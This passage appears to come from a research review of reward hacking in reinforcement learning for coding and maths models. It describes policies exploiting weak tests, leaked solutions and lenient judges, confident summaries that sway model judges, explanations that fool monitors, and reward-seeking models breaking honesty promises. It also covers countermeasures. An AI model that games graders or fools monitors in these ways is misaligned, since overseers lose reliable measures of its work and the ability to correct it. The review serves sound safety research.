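Using the original tests instead of the larger set inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on what the models learned. After 400 steps, the models trained with the larger set were ahead by only 0.2 points, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. Yet in Zhang's audit, 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were actually wrong. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and training did not make them more common.

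This result is evidence against treating weak tests as the most harmful flaw. But it comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions, and an agent that can edit a whole repository has many more ways to pass a weak test. Zhang also found a way to screen for the problem that takes little compute. Running sixteen programs per task from the untrained model against both sets of tests predicted well which tasks would later reward failing programs (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect).

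In arithmetic, repeated errors can do much more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built checkers that each consistently made one kind of mistake, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. When a checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When a checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, almost every attempt earned the reward by about training step 50, and progress stalled. Another checker accepted a certain kind of wrong answer and drove accuracy almost to zero, even though it had made few mistakes at the start.

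Models may find it harder to adapt to over-strict coding tests than to the rejection of one format. A model can drop one format everywhere, but each over-strict test requires a different name or message, so passing one does not help with the next. Rejecting correct answers can do lasting harm in mathematics too. In one of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, repairing such rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

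Tolerance of reward errors also depends on the model. In another study from the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi write that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet. Shum and colleagues came close when they compared runs with a good and a poor judge, but they did not vary the quality of the tasks.

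## Whether models in training learn to exploit the graders

One of the faulty checkers that Egashira and colleagues built made few mistakes at first but accepted one kind of wrong answer. Training pushed the policy toward that kind of answer until accuracy had fallen almost to zero. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing better work. Critics of model graders expect it wherever a model assigns the reward. Supporters think tests, spare graders and regular checks can contain it. The risk also depends on what the grader is used for.

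### Optimisation pressure on each kind of grader

Each training step compares attempts and favours those the grader scores higher, so a model can learn to exploit the grader without intending to cheat. If presenting a wrong patch in a certain way raises its score, training will favour that presentation.

A model in training can learn to exploit the tests that a screening grader let through, although it cannot influence the grader's decisions. Weak tests are the most likely to remain after screening because most screening rubrics barely cover them.

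Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, estimated how often such tests had rewarded wrong fixes in real training data. SWE-smith, a collection of tasks with deliberately inserted bugs, includes the successful attempts that its developers used to fine-tune a coding model. Rajan took 873 of these attempts whose patches differed from the reference fix and ran each patch and its reference fix on the same inputs. For 169 patches (19.4%), the results differed on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewer classified 60 of these patches (6.9% of the 873) as wrong and most of the others as harmless variations, such as a different ordering. Some of the wrong patches contained special handling for the test's own inputs. The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training data. No person checked these labels, and a second model reviewer's labels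 gave a rate of about 10% for SWE-smith.

A stronger policy may be able to exploit tests that a weaker one can't. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the issue. It found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix for 22.4% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Both models could read the fail-to-pass tests, which a policy normally can't, so these rates are probably higher than training would produce. Even so, tests that pass screening at the start of a long training run may become exploitable as the policy improves.

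Some exploits rely on the software environment rather than the issue or the tests. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which copies of the correct code remained in the environment. The policy used such leaks in 12.33% of its attempts at one group of coding tasks and in 42.84% of the rewarded attempts. A screening grader that reads only the issue, the fix and the tests would have approved these tasks.

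The Qwen team trained the building agent in *SWE-Universe* on a model's attempts at building environments, keeping only those whose scripts worked and passed a detector of fake scripts. Suppose 10 of 100 working scripts are fake and the detector catches eight. The training set then has 92 scripts, including two fakes of a kind that the detector can't recognise. The builder learns to avoid the obvious fakes, but it may also learn to write the kind that the detector misses. The builder's reported gap of 4.06 points between all successes and genuine ones counts only the fakes that the detector recognises, so it could be small whether or not this happens. The pressure to exploit the detector is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, where the selection repeats for hundreds of steps. Checking a few hundred accepted scripts by hand would show whether the selection did any harm.

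### What the R2E-Gym judge relies on

A policy can more easily exploit a judge that relies on something other than the code. Jain and colleagues trained versions of their judge that read different parts of an attempt, to find out what it relied on. The middle row of the table apparently describes a version that read everything except the agent's reasoning.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy | Tasks solved by choosing among 26 attempts |
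|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record of the attempt | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| The same without the agent's reasoning | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

The figures only partly support Jain and colleagues' conclusion that the judge depends heavily on the agent's reasoning. Removing the whole record lowered selection performance by 5.2 points, while removing just the reasoning lowered it by 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, which could be chance. Most of the loss in selection therefore came from removing the commands and their output, which include real evidence such as test results. The accuracy figures support the conclusion better, since the reasoning accounts for 3 of the 3.8 points lost. No version of the judge received the record without the patch, so nobody knows how well it could do from the agent's account alone.

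Jain and colleagues also examined a wrong fix for the mathematics library SymPy, sympy-24443, which the judge had called correct. When a language model produces the next word, it gives each part of its input a numerical weight, called attention. They slid a window along the record and measured the average attention within it when the judge answered YES. The two passages with the highest averages were the agent's own closing remarks. In one, the agent listed what it had done, including handling unusual cases, and in the other it said that the fix worked.

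This is one example, and high attention to a passage does not prove that the passage caused the verdict. Deleting the remarks and scoring the attempt again would have been a more direct test. But the explanation is plausible, because agents that have solved a task probably sound confident more often than those that have not.

The link between a confident summary and a correct patch can hold while a judge only selects patches and break once its scores become the reward. An agent can write a confident summary whether or not its patch works. For example, a careful judge might score four wrong patches 0.2 each, but a confident summary could raise one of them to 0.5. If each score is compared with the average of the other three, that attempt has an advantage of 0.3 and the others have −0.1, so training favours the summary. As such summaries spread to wrong attempts, confidence becomes a weaker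 sign of correctness, but a judge with fixed weights keeps rewarding it. Under the combined reward in SWE-RM, this could happen on any task where every patch fails the tests and only the judge's scores differ.

One result in coding suggests that models in training may learn to exploit their graders. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that 29% of reward hacks included explanations after the code when a model judge monitored training, compared with 5% without a monitor. It also reports that the judge made slightly more errors when such explanations were present.

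One remedy is to hide the agent's account from the judge, as Raghavendra and colleagues did when they had GPT-5 grade only the patch. In R2E-Gym, that would have removed most of the judge's benefit. A compromise would be to show the judge the commands and their output but not the agent's comments, which according to the table reduces the benefit only slightly. But the policy would still choose which commands to run, and could learn to run only checks that pass.

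### Training runs where the score rose and quality did not

The clearest experiments come from outside coding. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a known flaw into a judge, and the policy learned to exploit it. A larger Qwen model scored answers from the policy, Qwen3-4B, against a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the score if an answer had one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise of its own quality. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged.

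In six of eight runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The divergence began anywhere between step 68 and step 478, and it began earlier when the irrelevant feature already tended to appear in good answers. The damage also showed on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Judge without a bonus | 47.4 |
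| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Training with the self-praise bonus left the model worse than it was before. The bonus was artificial, so the experiment shows how a policy responds to a flaw in its judge but doesn't measure how often real judges have flaws that large.

Real judges have exploitable flaws. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a training run that collapsed. The judge compared each answer with a correct reference answer but still accepted some very short texts that contained no solution, and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

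In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They tried two rewards that scored each investigation by itself, and Haiku learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. This is much like a coding agent claiming to have a working fix when it has none.

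The evidence from coding is thinner. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team reports that judges that scored web pages by reading the source code could be exploited through length, while a judge that operated each page in a browser resisted this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt without changing its weights. The optimiser identified terms the judge favoured and made the agent include them in every explanation, which raised the score without adding substance. *Maco-RL* attributes repeated reward collapses on a set of agent tasks partly to a lenient model grader that failed to penalise invalid commands, although that may be simple misgrading rather than exploitation.

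None of these experiments trained a model to fix bugs in real repositories with a judge's scores as the only reward while separately measuring the true quality of the fixes. The SWE-RM runs came closest. One of them failed because the judge was poor, but Shum and colleagues did not establish whether the model had exploited a particular flaw in the judge or had simply learned from noisy scores.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

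Knowing that a judge has flaws does not reveal which of them will matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that a policy first exploits the flaw that earns it the most rewards at the start of training:

exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The runs had 256 attempts per step. If 2% of the attempts contain a certain empty answer and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure (the expected number of rewards it earns per step) is about 3. An empty answer that appears in 0.5% of attempts has an exposure of about 1.2, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

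To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. They first fine-tuned the model to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at different low rates, and calculated the exposure of each kind before reinforcement learning began. A hidden rule-based checker measured the true results. The model exploited a flaw in the judge in 12 of 36 runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The kind of empty answer that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

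A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs on hard problems. It exploited another, with an accuracy of 0.933, in only one of three runs, because that judge accepted the empty answers less often. Agreement with human labels, the usual measure of a model grader, could be misleading in the same way.

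Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training algorithm divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group of attempts, so a rare success counts for more. If one of eight attempts earns the reward, its advantage is about 2.5. If six do, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, the only rewarded attempt may be an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts, and that answer then gets the large advantage.

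The risk of exploits is a further reason to screen out impossible tasks. If an exploit can earn the reward on such a task, no other kind of attempt will, so training will strongly favour the exploit. Lyu and colleagues did not test this on code, but the same arithmetic applies to it.

The policy was small and had to learn the empty answers first. Without that preparation, it produced them in 19 of about 175,000 attempts and did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. This result is more reassuring about bizarre exploits than about confident summaries. Coding agents already write such summaries often, so the risk of exploitation depends mostly on how easily the summaries sway the judge.

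### Models that aim at the grader

In these experiments, a policy finds a flaw in the grader by chance, and training reinforces the behavior that exploits it. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and produce that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to help the user.

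Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, while the other copy learns the reverse. Both then do ordinary programming tasks. The measure compares how often they use the style, in log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

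gap = log-odds when the grader prefers the style − log-odds when users prefer it

If the copies use the style 70% and 30% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85 and −0.85, a gap of 1.7 in the grader's favour. The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice makes the code better. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party.

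They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run. The gap changed little when the documents put users in conflict with OpenAI's leadership and involved no grader.

In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

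These results concern coding models, not the accuracy of any grader. They matter here because a reward-seeking policy might exploit a judge quickly. In the mathematics runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy clearly exploited a flaw only after receiving between 234 and 804 rewards for it. A model that reasons about what the judge checks might need far fewer.

Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The version trained to cheat shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Rewarding patches that trick a weak test may therefore also affect how a model behaves on other tasks.

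The trend may not hold for other models. It comes from a single training run and varied between sets of tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such trend. Olmo's training may have been too short, or too different from the original run, to produce it.

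*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates, split evenly across kinds of task. With 10 kinds, up to 1,000 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one of them, but with 1,000 kinds, only 10 can. All 10,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, with reward-seeking prevailing if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

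Developers of coding data want variety, and the largest collections cover tens of thousands of projects. Solving the task honestly works across varied projects, just as reward-seeking does, so variety should favour reward-seeking only to the extent that graders reward something other than honest work. The prediction that variety encourages reward-seeking therefore makes accurate graders more important, but it is not an argument against varied data. Nobody has yet tested this prediction by training coding agents on more and less varied collections with equally faulty graders.

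### Countermeasures

A developer can let the judge's score count only if the patch passes the tests:

reward = judge score if the patch passes, otherwise 0

Under this rule, a patch that fails the tests earns nothing even if the judge scores it highly, whereas it could earn almost 1 in SWE-RM. However, the policy again learns nothing from tasks whose over-strict tests reject every correct fix. The rule also does not protect against weak tests, because wrong patches pass them and only the judge can catch the errors.

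The evidence for such rules is indirect. *Maco-RL* strengthened its checks on what the agent had executed, shortened attempts and gave malformed commands a reward of zero. Training stayed stable for the next 100 steps, but because it made these changes together, the effect of each is unknown. Rajan had a judge decide whether newly written tests would block known exploits. In the 61 cases where running the tests could check its answer, the judge was wrong 30 times. It did better among tests that had first passed on the reference fix, but it was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases, too often to be trusted.

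A separate grader kept out of training can reveal exploitation that the reward hides. If the training judge's score rises and the separate grader's does not, the developer can stop the run. *EvilGenie* (2025) suggests that this can work for short programs. On unambiguous contest problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution as cheating and, as far as the researchers know, missed no real case. They expect detection to be harder in larger codebases and cite worse results on SWE-bench.

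A separate grader helps only if it does not share the training judge's weakness. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on instruction-following with the self-praise bonus, it scored 23.7 on one benchmark of that skill, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the same model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus. They suspect this evaluator shares the flawed judge's biases. Tests held out of training would be more independent than a second model.

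Developers can also repair or replace a judge as its flaws emerge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* retrained its judge to reject the texts that had fooled it, and the new judge performed as well as before on ordinary evaluations. But a policy can then exploit another flaw. Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one pattern in four runs, and the policy switched to another pattern every time. They had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs, so a developer could look for the patterns likely to come next before training and fix several at once. Measuring how often the policy produced each pattern took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the attempts in one run.

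The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective and that graders must improve along with the policy. For bug-fixing, the team combined a screening grader with a monitor that checks how the agent reached its patch, for example whether it looked up the published solution. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This is the strongest result for any countermeasure in coding, though it concerns cheating on tests rather than fooling a judge. The screening grader also helped by itself, as reinforcement learning on the tasks it approved gave better results than unfiltered tasks did on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

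Changing what a judge is asked to do can make it harder to exploit. Rosu and Wang had more success when their judge compared two investigations of the same model than when it scored each one separately. They still had to include models with no hidden behavior, because otherwise the policy raised too many false alarms.

People can check a sample of attempts when they cannot read them all. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes many new kinds of reward hacking in the later stages of training. The model's developers improved an automatic blocker and then read attempts by hand to confirm that it worked. If 5% of attempts contain an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one, but if 1% do, the chance is 63%. Reading the highest-scoring attempts, or those on which the tests and the judge disagree, should find rare exploits sooner.

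Each check of a grader against human labels has to use a new sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a set of 15 directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the judge agreed with the human labels only 51.9% of the time.
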